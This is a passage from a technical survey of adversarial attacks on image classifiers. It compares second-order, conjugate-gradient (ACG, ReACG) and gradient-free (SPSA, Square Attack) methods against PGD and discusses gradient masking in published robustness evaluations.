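This is the variance of a when class i has probability pᵢ, so it is never negative. H is therefore positive semidefinite, and the loss is convex within the region. Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries*. They also point out that the loss may not be convex overall, because its slope can change abruptly where two regions meet. In a ReLU network, the downward bend in the two-pixel example could therefore arise only from crossing between regions.

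H also has very low rank. Yao and colleagues give the number of classes as an upper bound, which can be lowered by one because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. For a CIFAR-10 image, the loss within one region therefore curves in at most nine of 3,072 independent directions.

A convex function on a box reaches its maximum at a corner, so if the whole L∞ cube lay inside one linear region, some best attack would push every pixel to its limit. FGSM also moves to a corner, though not necessarily the best one. Some attacks that use only the predicted label search only the corners, relying on the observation that successful L∞ perturbations often lie there (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*). In practice, the cube usually spans many linear regions, so the maximum can also lie away from the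 corners.

Newton's method is poorly suited to attacks where the loss is convex. There the Hessian H is positive semidefinite, so the Newton step −H⁻¹g, where g is the gradient, moves toward a minimum of the loss. H also has no inverse, so an attack has to use an approximate one. Attackers can reverse the sign and step along +H⁻¹g, which increases the loss, but this step divides the slope in each direction by the curvature, so it favours directions in which the loss hardly bends. To maximize a convex function, an attack should favour directions in which the loss bends upward most.

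Suppose two directions have the same slope of 1, but the first has a curvature of 10 and the second a curvature of 1. For a step of length 1, the quadratic approximation gives these increases in loss:

| Step | Direction | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Along H⁻¹g | (0.10, 1.00) | 1.64 |
| Along the gradient | (0.71, 0.71) | 4.16 |
| Trust-region solution | (1.00, 0.10) | 6.05 |

Curvature helps an attack only if the attack multiplies by the Hessian H rather than by its inverse. With two classes, H has rank one and H⁻¹g points exactly along the gradient g, so inverting H gives the attack no new direction.

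### Attacks that invert the Hessian

Yao and colleagues compared steps along H⁻¹g with steps along the gradient. They used the same budgets for both, 0.1 (L∞) and 2.8 (L2) on MNIST, and 0.02 and 1.2 on CIFAR-10. These are the accuracies of the normally trained models:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.32% | 79.46% |
| L∞, sign of the gradient | 60.37% | 15.25% |
| L∞, sign of H⁻¹g | 82.04% | 29.64% |
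| L2, along the gradient | 14.32% | 12.37% |
| L2, along H⁻¹g | 33.21% | 22.93% |

The second-order attack was weaker in all four comparisons. Yao and colleagues nevertheless say it looked good on MNIST, and concede only that it was mostly weaker on CIFAR-10. They suggest that the low rank of H caused numerical trouble for their solver, and that an attack should aim for the decision boundary instead of just maximizing the loss. The attack may also have been weaker because H⁻¹g tends to be larger along flat directions. Their MNIST baselines were not well tuned, since ten steps of FGSM left accuracy at 77.27%, higher than the 60.37% left by a single step.

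Qian, Wang and colleagues (2022) had more success with the same direction in *Hessian-Free Second-Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Learning*. Their attack, SOAE, approximates H⁻¹g by a weighted sum of g, Hg, H²g and so on. It computes each term from the previous one, using finite differences to approximate multiplication by H, and uses the weights that bring H times the sum closest to g. It then takes a step, clips the result to the budget and repeats.

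On a CIFAR-10 model trained on PGD examples, accuracy fell to 42.86% under 20-step PGD, 40.59% under AutoAttack and 38.19% under SOAE, all with an L∞ budget of 8/255. For at least 2.4% of the test images, then, SOAE succeeded where all four attacks in AutoAttack failed. Across 12 CIFAR-10 models with various robust training methods, SOAE reduced accuracy more than AutoAttack on eight, by 0.02 to 3.48 points, and less on the other four. Two of those four were trained with a curvature penalty, and on one of these two, accuracy was 35.45% under SOAE and 19.66% under AutoAttack.

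These results would be the best evidence for second-order attacks, but the paper's MNIST figures look doubtful. Its PGD-trained ResNet-18 had only 86.34% accuracy without an attack, and 55.89% under PGD with a budget of 8/255. Another group's smaller PGD-trained network, described below, kept 92.5% accuracy under PGD with a budget almost ten times as large.

SOAE also takes much more computation per step than PGD. Qian and colleagues report that it matches 7- or 20-step PGD in fewer than four iterations. But at the precision they recommend, each iteration on CIFAR-10 uses 65 to 117 Hessian-vector products, and each product requires another gradient. Four iterations therefore take at least 260 gradients, compared with 20 for PGD. A fair test would give PGD the same number of gradients, spread over several random starts.

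### A second-order attack that averages out the curvature

Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) reported a much larger effect in *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training*. They argue that adversarial training can flatten the loss around each image, leaving PGD almost no gradient to follow. If g is zero, only the term ½ δᵀHδ remains, and the best small step is along the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue. Repeatedly multiplying a random vector by H turns it toward this eigenvector. Li and colleagues multiply a random vector d only once, and they approximate Hd by the gradient at x + d because they assume the gradient at x is zero.

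The attack then averages the gradient at x + d over many random vectors d, which removes the second-order part. To first order in d, this gradient is g + Hd, where g and H are the gradient and Hessian of the loss at x. Because d averages to zero, Hd does too, leaving g. With a finite number of samples, some of the Hd term remains as noise. The attack is therefore essentially PGD on a smoothed loss. The smoothing can still help, because it uses gradients from outside the flat spot or the current linear region.

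Li and colleagues tested MNIST models that had trained on either L∞ or L2 examples. Under L2 attack, PGD and the new method had the same budget of 4.0:

| Training method and distance | Accuracy under L2 PGD | Accuracy under the new L2 attack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training, L∞ | 92.8% | 0.0% |
| TRADES, L∞ | 91.7% | 3.2% |
| PGD training, L2 | 97.0% | 96.6% |
| TRADES, L2 | 91.7% | 81.7% |
| Ensemble training, L∞ | 65.3% | 65.8% |

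(TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalizes differences between a model's outputs on clean and perturbed images. Ensemble training borrows adversarial examples from other models.)

On the first model, the new attack found errors on 92.8% of the test images where PGD had failed, with the same distance and budget. Such a large gap is a sign of gradient masking. Li and colleagues found much smaller gradients along PGD's path on the TRADES model than on a normally trained one, which supports this explanation. When the attack used the same distance as the training, the advantage was usually small. On the first model, for example, L∞ PGD left 92.5% accuracy and the L∞ version of the new attack left 91.3%. Li and colleagues saw no similar effect on CIFAR-10. Their experiment is good evidence that a standard L2 attack can badly overestimate robustness, but the new attack is more like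 the gradient averaging of Athalye and colleagues than like Newton's method.

### BFGS on a few pixels

If an attack is limited to a few pixels, the Hessian is small enough to store. Zhang and colleagues' LP-BFGS attack ranks all pixel values by how much they contribute to the model's answer, then runs full BFGS on the top k. For k = 1,000, the matrix has a million entries, compared with almost 39 billion for the whole image.

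Their comparison comes unusually close to isolating the optimizer. They gave Carlini and Wagner's attack (C&W) the same pixels, the same weight c and the same 200 iterations, and ran LP-BFGS with two main losses. One was the CW loss, which C&W also uses, and the other was cross-entropy. These are the success rates on ImageNet with a ResNet-34:

| Pixel values changed | C&W (Adam) | BFGS, CW loss | BFGS, cross-entropy |
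|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 22.32% | 22.63% | 24.46% |
| 400 | 85.06% | 76.26% | 89.31% |
| 1,000 | 96.17% | 83.87% | 97.60% |

With the CW loss, BFGS was about as good as Adam on 40 pixel values but much worse on 400 and 1,000. It beat Adam on the larger sets only with cross-entropy, so the gain may come from the loss rather than the curvature. On a small CIFAR-10 network, BFGS with the CW loss beat C&W with 20 pixel values, by 59.58% to 55.46%, but not with 100.

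LP-BFGS found some errors that C&W missed, but it used a different loss and made much larger changes. With 1,000 pixel values, BFGS with cross-entropy made changes with an average L2 size of 12.75, compared with 1.86 for C&W, and took about four times as long. Zhang and colleagues did not compare LP-BFGS with PGD.

### Better starting points for PGD

Using curvature to choose where PGD starts takes less computation. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, noticed that successful random starts tend to lie where the gradient grows quickly. They replaced the random start with an approximate top eigenvector of the Hessian, H. Like Li and colleagues, they multiply a random vector by H only once, but they subtract the gradient at x and do not average, so the result keeps the curvature information. A second version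 starts with a single BFGS step.

The formula for H suggests why even one multiplication helps. Within a linear region, Hd is always a combination of the few directions along which the differences between logits change. A random vector in 3,072 dimensions has only about 5% of its length in any given nine-dimensional subspace, so most of a random start has no effect on the model's answer, and multiplying by H removes that part.

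Lee and Chandrakasan tested this on a CIFAR-10 network trained with excessive weight decay, a penalty on large weights. With perturbations limited to an L2 norm of 0.5 and five backward passes per attack, accuracy fell to 7.11% under plain PGD, 4.82% under PGD started from the eigenvector, and 3.60% under PGD started from the BFGS step. Computing either new starting point takes two of the five passes, so those attacks had three PGD steps. With 100 iterations, however, plain PGD reduced accuracy to less than 0.1%. The new starting points therefore saved steps, but a longer PGD run would also have found nearly all the errors they added.

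The benefit is probably smaller on robust models. Lee and Chandrakasan also corrected for vanishing losses and for the kinks in ReLU and pooling layers. An adversarially trained model had 65.58% accuracy under PGD and still had 64.82% under their corrected attack.

### The Brendel-Bethge attack

In 2019 Wieland Brendel, Matthias Bethge and colleagues published an attack that solves a trust-region problem without a Hessian. This minimum-distance attack starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong, such as a photograph of another class. It searches along the line to the original image x until it reaches a point x̃ on the decision boundary, where the margin loss is zero. It then follows the boundary toward the original. Each step solves the problem

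minimize ‖x̃ + δ − x‖ subject to bᵀδ = k, ‖δ‖₂ ≤ r and every pixel of x̃ + δ in [0, 1].

Here b is the gradient of the margin loss at x̃, and k is the change in margin needed to bring the attack back to the boundary. The first constraint approximates the boundary as flat, and the trust radius r keeps the step short enough for that approximation to be reasonable.

In the two-pixel example, suppose the attack has reached the boundary at a change of (0.08, 0). The gradient there is (1, 0.4) and k is zero. With r = 0.0215, the step that reduces the L∞ distance most leads to about (0.072, 0.02). Because the boundary is curved, this point is slightly on the correct side, with a margin of −0.004. The gradient is now (1, 0), and the shortest step back to the boundary leads to (0.076, 0.02). This is the smallest L∞ change that reaches the boundary. PGD's successful change was 0.10.

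The attack by Brendel and colleagues starts from a misclassified image and follows the decision boundary, which helps when gradients near the original image are misleading. The two highest logits are equal at the boundary, so the rounding problem that can erase the gradient of cross-entropy does not arise. They tested the attack on six models under L0 (the number of changed pixels), L1, L2 and L∞ distances, and reported that it found smaller changes than the leading gradient attacks, used fewer queries and was less affected by gradient masking. Some of these smaller changes may fall within a budget at which PGD fails, so the attack can find new errors. But it uses only first derivatives, so its success comes from following the boundary, not from second-order information.

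### Curvature from gradients that training already computes

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) use curvature to reduce the computation that adversarial training needs. Their method, *SORA*, takes a single attack step per image and aims to prevent catastrophic overfitting. It uses two gradients that training already computes, one before the step and one after it, to estimate how large the step should be.

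Let p be the sign of the first gradient g, and g′ the gradient after a step of size α along p. The slope of the loss along p is ‖g‖₁ before the step and pᵀg′ after it. If the ratio of the second to the first is ρ, and the slope falls at a constant rate, it reaches zero at a step size of

α / (1 − ρ).

For instance, if a step of 0.01 reduces the slope to 80% of its original value, the loss peaks at 0.05. This is the secant estimate from quasi-Newton methods, applied to a single direction. SORA replaces α with a constant 0.02, uses a running average of ρ from earlier batches, and caps the result at twice the budget. It gives each pixel value a random step size between zero and the capped result.

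Within a single linear region the loss is convex, so the slope along p cannot fall and SORA takes the largest step allowed. On CIFAR-10 it took that step for almost all of training. On PathMNIST, a collection of medical tissue images, it kept adjusting the step, and the resulting model had 35.54% accuracy against AutoAttack, compared with 1.90% for N-FGSM, another single-step method. Removing the curvature-based step size lowered SORA's accuracy on PathMNIST under ten-step PGD from 45.56% to 17.23%.

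SORA saves computation in training, but it was not designed to find errors that PGD misses. It limits perturbations only to valid pixel values, so they can exceed the nominal budget. It would therefore need changes before it could serve as an evaluation attack.

### Estimating curvature from labels alone

An attacker who sees only the predicted label cannot compute the Hessian of the loss, but can estimate how sharply the decision boundary bends. Sun (2025) does this in *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (CDBA), which builds on an earlier attack, CGBA. Each round searches a plane containing the original image, the current boundary point and an estimated direction into the wrong class. CGBA's search along a semicircle finds a second boundary point. Sun then assumes the boundary near the two points is an arc of a circle. Each possible curvature gives a different circle, with a different point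 closest to the original image. The attack searches along the curve of these closest points until the label changes, which yields a nearer adversarial example and an estimate of the curvature.

Sun compared CDBA with CGBA-H, the version of CGBA for targeted attacks, on 100 pairs of ImageNet photographs. After 1,000 queries, the average L2 change was 62.78 for CDBA, less than 2% below the 63.91 for CGBA-H. Without a parameter that shortens the curvature-based move, CDBA did slightly worse than CGBA-H, at 64.23. Sun reports only distances, so it is unknown whether the improvement brought any image within a fixed limit on the L2 change.

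The curvature estimates showed much flatter boundaries in adversarially trained models than in normally trained ones, so a curvature-based search has less to exploit on the models that are hardest to attack. TtBA, a label-only attack described by Liu and colleagues, instead uses boundary curvature to detect when the search is stuck in a local optimum.

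## Why do conjugate-gradient attacks find slightly more errors?

Conjugate-gradient methods add part of the previous search direction to each new gradient, which gives them some of the benefit of curvature without computing a Hessian. The Auto Conjugate Gradient attack (ACG), which uses this method to find adversarial examples, finds more errors than APGD on almost every robust model its developers tried, though usually by one percentage point or less. This is probably because ACG explores the allowed region more widely, not because it uses curvature well.

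### Conjugate directions on a stretched hill

Suppose the loss has a single peak at (0, 0) and curves nine times as sharply in one direction as in the other:

L(u, v) = −½ (u² + 9v²).

At (9, 1) the gradient is (−9, −9). Gradient ascent with the best step length goes to (7.2, −0.8), then to (5.76, 0.64). It zigzags across the ridge, and each step removes only 20% of the remaining distance, so 11% of the original distance is left after ten steps.

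The conjugate gradient method takes the same first step. At (7.2, −0.8) the gradient is (−7.2, 7.2), and the method adds 0.64 times the previous direction:

(−7.2, 7.2) + 0.64 (−9, −9) = (−12.96, 1.44).

This direction points straight at the peak, so the second step ends the search. The first step brought the slope along the old direction to zero, and 0.64 is the factor for which moving along the new direction leaves that slope unchanged. Two such directions are called conjugate. For a quadratic loss with a peak and d variables, the method needs at most d steps if the step lengths are exact.

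### The ACG update

ACG starts along the gradient, so s₀ = g₀. At each later iteration it computes

y = gₖ₋₁ − gₖ

β = −⟨gₖ, y⟩ / ⟨sₖ₋₁, y⟩

sₖ = gₖ + β sₖ₋₁

xₖ₊₁ = P( xₖ + η · sign(sₖ) ).

Here gₖ is the gradient of the loss, sₖ the search direction, η the step size and P the projection. The Hestenes-Stiefel coefficient, β, makes sₖ perpendicular to y, the latest change in the gradient. Quasi-Newton methods use the same change to estimate curvature. ACG halves η by APGD's rule but drops APGD's momentum term. Both attacks compute one gradient per iteration, so their steps take nearly the same computation.

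The guarantee of reaching the peak in d steps doesn't apply to the attack, because a classifier's loss is not quadratic, η is not the best step length, and the attack moves along the signs of sₖ instead of sₖ itself. Yamamura and colleagues describe their method only as inspired by conjugate gradients, and say they chose it hoping for a more diverse search.

ACG uses only the sign of the search direction at each pixel, so β often has no effect on how a pixel moves. ACG moves a pixel the opposite way from PGD only if β times the previous direction has the opposite sign to the new derivative and a larger magnitude.

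### A step where the sign flips

Take two pixels with an L∞ budget of 0.10, a step size of 0.05 and the margin loss

m(u, v) = −0.07 + u + 0.6v − 2.5 (u + v)².

The last term makes raising one pixel less useful once the other has been raised. At the original image the gradient is (1, 0.6), so PGD and ACG both move to (0.05, 0.05), where m is −0.015 and the gradient is (0.5, 0.1). Both derivatives are still positive, so PGD raises both pixels again and reaches (0.10, 0.10), where m is −0.010 and the classifier still labels the image correctly.

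For ACG, y is (0.5, 0.5) and β is −0.30/0.80 = −0.375. The new direction is

(0.5, 0.1) − 0.375 (1, 0.6) = (0.125, −0.125).

The sign of the direction's second component has flipped, so ACG moves to (0.10, 0), where m is +0.005 and the classifier is wrong. If β had been −0.1, the direction would have been (0.4, 0.04), and ACG would have taken the same step as PGD.

PGD also finds an error in this example, one step later, at (0.10, 0.05). The flip only saved a step here, but on a loss with many peaks it can also send the attack toward a different peak.

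If the loss were linear, flipping pixel i's step to the wrong direction would make the loss rise by 2η|gᵢ| less, which is 0.01 in the example. ACG tends to flip pixels whose current derivative is small compared with their part of the old direction, and those flips reduce the rise least.

### Sixty-four robust models

Yamamura and colleagues compared the two attacks on 64 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Both attacks maximized the CW loss. With five starting points each, ACG had the higher success rate on 63 models.

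A single ACG run also matched or beat five APGD runs on 49 of the 64 models, with about a fifth of the computation. The ACG run involves no randomness, so a lucky start cannot explain the result.

However, five random starts may not be the best use of APGD's extra computation. Experiments in *Appropriate Balance of Diversification and Intensification Improves Performance and Efficiency* (Yamamura, Oe and colleagues, 2024) suggest that restarts add little diversity to a search. Beating five APGD runs is therefore less impressive than the fivefold difference in computation suggests.

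### Longer moves and more target classes

The developers base their explanation on the CW loss. At each step, its gradient pushes the image toward the wrong class that currently scores highest. If that class never changes, the attack uses all its steps on it, even if another class would have been easier to reach.

Yamamura, Oe and colleagues (2024) report in *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* that ACG's search points move farther per iteration than APGD's, and that the runner-up class varies more. They hypothesize that the longer moves cause this variation, and that the variation helps ACG find more errors.

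To measure how widely an attack searches, the 2022 work introduced the Diversity Index. It takes the latest search points, ten in the published plots, and links every two that lie within a distance θ of each other. For each point, it then computes the share of pairs of neighbours that are themselves linked. The average of these shares is the clustering coefficient C(θ), and the index is

DI = (1/M) ∫ (1 − C(θ)) dθ, with θ running from 0 to M.

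Three points at 0, 1 and 2 on a line are linked in a triangle only when θ reaches 2. With M = 4, their index is 2/4 = 0.5. If the points lie at 0, 0.1 and 0.2, the index is 0.05.

On three models, the index showed that both attacks searched widely at first and then narrowed down, with ACG more spread out than APGD in the early iterations. Yamamura and colleagues conclude that this early spread contributes to ACG's success. The plots are consistent with that conclusion but cannot establish it, since a random walk would also score high and find few errors. The index can also miss useful exploration, because two tight clusters of several points score low even if they are far apart and near different wrong classes.

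### ReACG, a version that moves farther still

If longer moves help, lengthening them further should help more. The 2024 paper on output diversity tested this with a modified attack, Rescaling-ACG (ReACG).

The first change in ReACG is meant to keep β from getting too large. The size of β was below 10 in some iterations but reached about 500 in others, which can happen when the denominator ⟨sₖ₋₁, y⟩ is close to zero. When β is that large, the new gradient has little effect on sₖ, and the signs of sₖ repeat the previous ones (or all reverse, if β is negative). ReACG checks whether |β| exceeds the average size of the ratio between the new gradient and the old direction. If so, it recomputes β from gradients scaled to length 1 and uses the new value if it is smaller.

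The second change keeps the step size large for longer. New checkpoints, found by an automated search on five CIFAR-10 models, delay the first possible halving from iteration 22 to iteration 43 in a 100-iteration run.

Yamamura and colleagues ran APGD, ACG and ReACG for 100 iterations from the original image on 30 RobustBench models. These are the robust accuracies for five of them with the CW loss:

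| Model | Dataset | APGD | ACG | ReACG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 (Wang) | CIFAR-10 | 71.57% | 71.25% | 71.17% |
| ResNet-152 + WideResNet-70-16 (Bai) | CIFAR-10 | 69.42% | 69.78% | 70.10% |
| XCiT-L12 | CIFAR-100 | 36.75% | 36.15% | 35.88% |
| Swin-L | ImageNet | 61.34% | 60.84% | 60.74% |
| ConvNeXt-T + ConvStem | ImageNet | 51.66% | 51.04% | 50.70% |

ReACG gave the lowest robust accuracy on 25 of the 30 models with the CW loss and on 28 with the DLR loss, including all ten ImageNet models with both losses. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so an attack has more alternatives to the first runner-up class.

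With the CW loss, however, APGD found more errors than ReACG on all three models by Bai and colleagues, each of which combines two networks. Even on models of this kind, ReACG found adversarial examples for some images where APGD failed, so running both attacks would find more errors than either alone.

Most of ReACG's improvement over APGD came from the original ACG. With the CW loss, ACG beat APGD on 27 of the 30 models, by 0.17 to 0.70 percentage points. On Swin-L with the DLR loss, robust accuracy was 61.76% under APGD, 60.78% under ACG and 60.56% under ReACG. On typical CIFAR models, ReACG was ahead of ACG up to about 200 iterations, but ACG was ahead from 400. On ImageNet, ReACG stayed ahead up to 1,000 iterations, the longest run tested.

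### Tests against stronger attacks

The ReACG experiments did not include the full AutoAttack ensemble. AutoAttack's targeted APGD tries several wrong classes in turn, which provides some of the class diversity that ACG gets from its search direction, so AutoAttack may find many of the same errors.

One comparison sets ACG against a different strong attack. *SoK* (2024), a survey of what attackers need to know about their targets, compares published results for ACG and Adaptive Auto Attack (A³) on 11 CIFAR-10 models. A³ chooses starting points that make the model's outputs diverse. Its average error rate was 42.13%, compared with 41.70% for ACG, which did better on only one model. (Both figures include images that the models got wrong without an attack.)

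Several attacks have beaten AutoAttack or ACG-style optimizers without using conjugate directions:

- *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) runs standard APGD but chooses its target classes differently. It fooled more images than AutoAttack on every robust model tested, on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.
- Pan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation*, take ordinary gradient-sign steps toward several target classes. For the first third of each 30-step cycle, they let the change exceed the budget, but they count a success only after clipping it back. This attack had a higher success rate than AutoAttack on 95 of 105 models, with about one sixteenth as many backward passes.
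- Guo, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *MOS-Attack*, use APGD to optimize several perturbations together on eight losses, so that each loss is high for at least one perturbation. They report better results than attacks with advanced gradient-based optimizers, a group in which they count ACG.

Starting points can also add diversity. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity can be Transferred*, start PGD from points that push the model's logits in a random direction. PGD did slightly better when they instead chose starting points by aiming at particular wrong classes.

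### Curvature or wider exploration?

These attacks find additional errors just by exploring more classes or more of the space. ACG may not work the same way, but two of its features also make curvature an unlikely explanation.

The first is what β measures. Within one linear region of a ReLU network, the gradient of the CW loss is constant until the runner-up class changes, so y is zero. Any nonzero y comes from crossing into another region or from a change of runner-up. For such a network, β therefore reflects abrupt changes in the gradient rather than the smooth curvature that the conjugate gradient method assumes. (Many newer robust models use smooth activation functions, and for them the argument is weaker.)

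The second is that rescaling β makes the attack slightly stronger, even though sₖ is then no longer perpendicular to y, which breaks the conjugacy condition. In an ablation on nine models, Yamamura and colleagues found that rescaling alone lowered robust accuracy on all nine with the DLR loss and on six with the CW loss. If ACG's advantage came from precise curvature information, rescaling should have weakened the attack.

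ACG's longer moves may not come from the conjugate direction either. APGD uses momentum, averaging each new step with the previous move. If a pixel's gradient sign alternates at every iteration and the pixel never reaches its limits, this averaging shrinks each move to 0.6η. ACG doesn't average its moves, so it moves every pixel by the full η unless the projection stops it. Part of its advantage may therefore come from leaving out momentum.

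Three experiments would distinguish between these explanations. Setting β to zero turns ACG into PGD with APGD's step rule and no momentum, so if ACG's advantage remains, the conjugate direction isn't its source. Replacing ACG's flips with the same number of random flips, among pixels with similarly small derivatives, would show whether it matters which pixels flip. Giving APGD ReACG's later checkpoints would show how much of ReACG's lead comes from keeping the steps large for longer.

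## When do gradient-free attacks succeed where PGD fails?

Gradient-free attacks sometimes find many more errors than PGD, although they use only the model's outputs and PGD also uses its gradients. In most of these cases, the model's gradients were missing or misleading, and gradient attacks could often find the same errors after researchers repaired the gradients or added many restarts. On ordinary adversarially trained models, gradient-free attacks have found few errors that PGD missed.

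### The argument from information

A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, and more, so Carlini and colleagues argue that there should be very few images on which a gradient-free attack succeeds and a gradient attack fails. If there are many, they consider this strong evidence of gradient masking and advise checking whether those images have anything in common.

PGD and gradient-free attacks have to be compared image by image. Suppose PGD leaves 50% robust accuracy and a gradient-free attack leaves 55%. The gradient-free attack may still have succeeded on some images where PGD failed. If those images make up 10% of the test set, robust accuracy is at most 40%.

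The argument is about what the two attackers could do, so an experiment that compares two particular algorithms doesn't directly test it. PGD can fail even when the gradients are good, because it can stop at a poor local maximum. When a gradient-free attack succeeds where PGD failed, PGD has certainly missed an adversarial example, but gradient masking is only one possible reason.

### SPSA, slopes measured over a finite distance

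SPSA replaces the gradient in PGD with the two-query estimate described in the first section. In the version that Uesato and colleagues used in 2018, each step works as follows:

1. Draw n random vectors whose entries are +1 or −1.
2. For each vector r, query the model at x + h·r and x − h·r, and turn the difference in loss into one estimate of the gradient.
3. Average the n estimates.
4. Move along the average and project the result back into the budget.

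They maximized the margin loss with h = 0.01 and n = 8,192, for up to 100 steps. Each vector takes two queries, so a single image can take 1.6 million queries.

So many vectors are necessary because each estimate is mostly noise. If the loss is linear over the distance h and its gradient is g, the noise in one estimate has an average squared length of (d − 1)‖g‖², where d is the number of pixel values. Averaging n estimates divides this by n. The cosine of the angle between the average and the true gradient is therefore about

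1 / √(1 + (d − 1)/n).

The cosine between the estimated and true gradients is 1 for a perfect estimate and 0 for a useless one. With 8,192 vectors, it is 0.85 for a CIFAR-10 image but only 0.23 for an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. However, errors in different steps of the attack partly cancel.

SPSA can do better than the exact gradient because it measures the slope over a finite distance. Suppose rounding inside the model turns the loss into a staircase that rises by 0.004 each time the input increases by 0.004. The derivative is zero on every stair, so PGD can't move. SPSA compares two points 0.02 apart, which is five stairs, and gets the correct average slope of 1.

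Fine ripples are another case. For the loss

L(u) = u + 0.002 sin(1000u),

the derivative is 1 + 2 cos(1000u), which has the wrong sign on a third of the line. Over a distance of 0.02, the ripple can change the difference in loss by at most 0.004, so SPSA's estimate always lies between 0.8 and 1.2.

### Square Attack, random patches at the edge of the budget

Square Attack does not estimate a gradient at all. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, based it on random search, which proposes random changes and keeps those that help. Under an L∞ budget, it works like this:

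1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour channel of each stripe by +ε or −ε at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position and a random sign for each colour channel.
3. Set the change everywhere in the square to +ε or −ε, according to the sign for that channel.
4. Query the model once. Keep the new square if the margin loss rises, and otherwise restore the old values.
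5. Return to step 2 until the model errs or the queries run out.

Except where a pixel would leave its valid range, every change has the full size ε, so the search only visits corners of the L∞ cube. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. With the default settings and a limit of 10,000 queries, they start at 7 by 7 pixels on a CIFAR-10 image and reach a single pixel after 2,000 queries. In the L2 version, all pixels share one budget, so the attack erases the change in one window and uses the freed budget in another.

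Square perturbations suit convolutional networks, whose filters process small square windows. A 6-by-6-pixel square contains 16 complete 3-by-3 windows, while a 3-by-12 strip has the same area but contains only 10. On an undefended ImageNet classifier, Andriushchenko and colleagues needed an average of 401 queries when they changed scattered pixels, each with its own random sign, and 73 when they changed squares with one sign per channel.

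Since the attack only compares loss values, flat stairs and fine ripples don't mislead it as they do PGD. It can also jump across a dip in the loss, because a single update may move a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other. (Later sections cover population-based searches and learned versions of Square Attack.)

### Defenses that relied on bad gradients

Uesato and colleagues define a model's obscurity to an attack as the gap between its true worst-case error and the error that the attack finds. They suspected that four published defenses had high obscurity to the attacks in their original evaluations, and attacked them again:

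| Defense | Accuracy under the earlier attack | Accuracy under the new attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression of the input | 15% | 0% | SPSA |
| PixelDefend | 75% | 10% | SPSA |
| High-level guided denoiser | 75% | 0% | PGD through the whole model |
| Random resizing and padding | 36% | 1% | Gradients sampled over the randomness |

The L∞ budget was 8/255 for PixelDefend, which they tested on CIFAR-10, and 2/255 for the others, which they tested on ImageNet.

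Only two of the four defenses needed a gradient-free attack. JPEG compression has no useful derivative because it rounds numbers. PixelDefend uses a generative model to move each image toward more typical images before classifying it, and the gradient vanishes over this long computation. SPSA treats either defense as a single function from image to output, so it needs no derivative. The denoiser didn't need a gradient-free attack because it is an ordinary differentiable network. The earlier evaluation attacked the classifier without the denoiser, in the hope that the adversarial examples would also work with the denoiser in place.

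These results are strong evidence that the original evaluations were wrong, but weaker evidence that gradient-free search beats a well-run PGD attack. This is because the earlier attacks on JPEG compression and PixelDefend also built their examples on the undefended classifier. PGD works on many such defenses when it uses the smooth approximations of Athalye and colleagues. PixelDefend was so slow to attack that Uesato and colleagues tested only 100 images.

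On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, SPSA was weaker than PGD. PGD reduced accuracy to 47% and SPSA reduced it to 51%. SPSA succeeded where PGD failed on only 0.2% of the 1,000 images.

### Where Square Attack beat PGD

Andriushchenko and colleagues compared Square Attack with white-box attacks on models that are hard to attack with gradients. The next table lists robust accuracies under one PGD run, PGD with many random restarts, and one run of Square Attack with 10,000 queries (L2) or 20,000 (L∞). Clean logit pairing trains a model to give similar logits to different images. Logit squeezing, which Mosbach and colleagues overcame with restarts, penalizes large logits.

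| Model | Budget | PGD, one run | PGD, many restarts | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L∞ adversarial training | L2, 2.0 | 79.6% | 59.8% (100) | 16.7% |
| MNIST, L∞ adversarial training | L2, 2.5 | 69.2% | 36.0% (100) | 2.4% |
| MNIST, logit squeezing | L∞, 0.3 | 70.6% | 5.0% (10,000) | 2.6% |
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | L∞, 0.3 | 62.4% | 4.1% (10,000) | 6.1% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | L∞, 16/255 | 27.0% | 1.7% (100) | 7.2% |
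| CIFAR-10, clean logit pairing | L∞, 16/255 | 2.8% | 0.0% (100) | 0.2% |

Square Attack's largest lead over PGD with many restarts is on the L∞-trained model under an L2 budget of 2.0. On at least 43% of the test images, it found an error that PGD had missed in 100 attempts. Restarts had lowered the model's accuracy under PGD from 79.6% to 59.8%, so more of them would probably have found more errors. Gradients can still work in this setting. Li and colleagues (see the section on second-order attacks) averaged gradients over random noise and reduced an L∞-trained MNIST model's accuracy to 0.0% under a larger L2 budget.

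Square Attack beat a single PGD run on all four logit defenses, but PGD with many restarts did better than Square Attack on three of them. Square Attack's advantage on these defenses is mainly that it needs less computation. On MNIST, PGD's 10,000 restarts, at up to 200 steps each, can take two million gradients per image.

Square Attack was also competitive with the best published white-box results on two standard MNIST models, using an L∞ budget of 0.3. On a model trained with TRADES, it left 92.58% robust accuracy, compared with 93.33% for the best white-box attack. On the Madry group's model, it left 88.25%, compared with 88.13%. These runs used up to a million queries per image (50 restarts of 20,000 queries). Because the differences are small and the attack used so much computation, the result on the TRADES model could be due to either poor local maxima or gradient masking.

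### Kernel machines with misleading gradients

In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (November 2026), Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues used SPSA to check for gradient masking in kernel-based classifiers. A kernel machine labels an image by its weighted similarity to the training images. A random-feature classifier approximates a kernel machine using thousands of waves with random frequencies, which makes it faster on large datasets.

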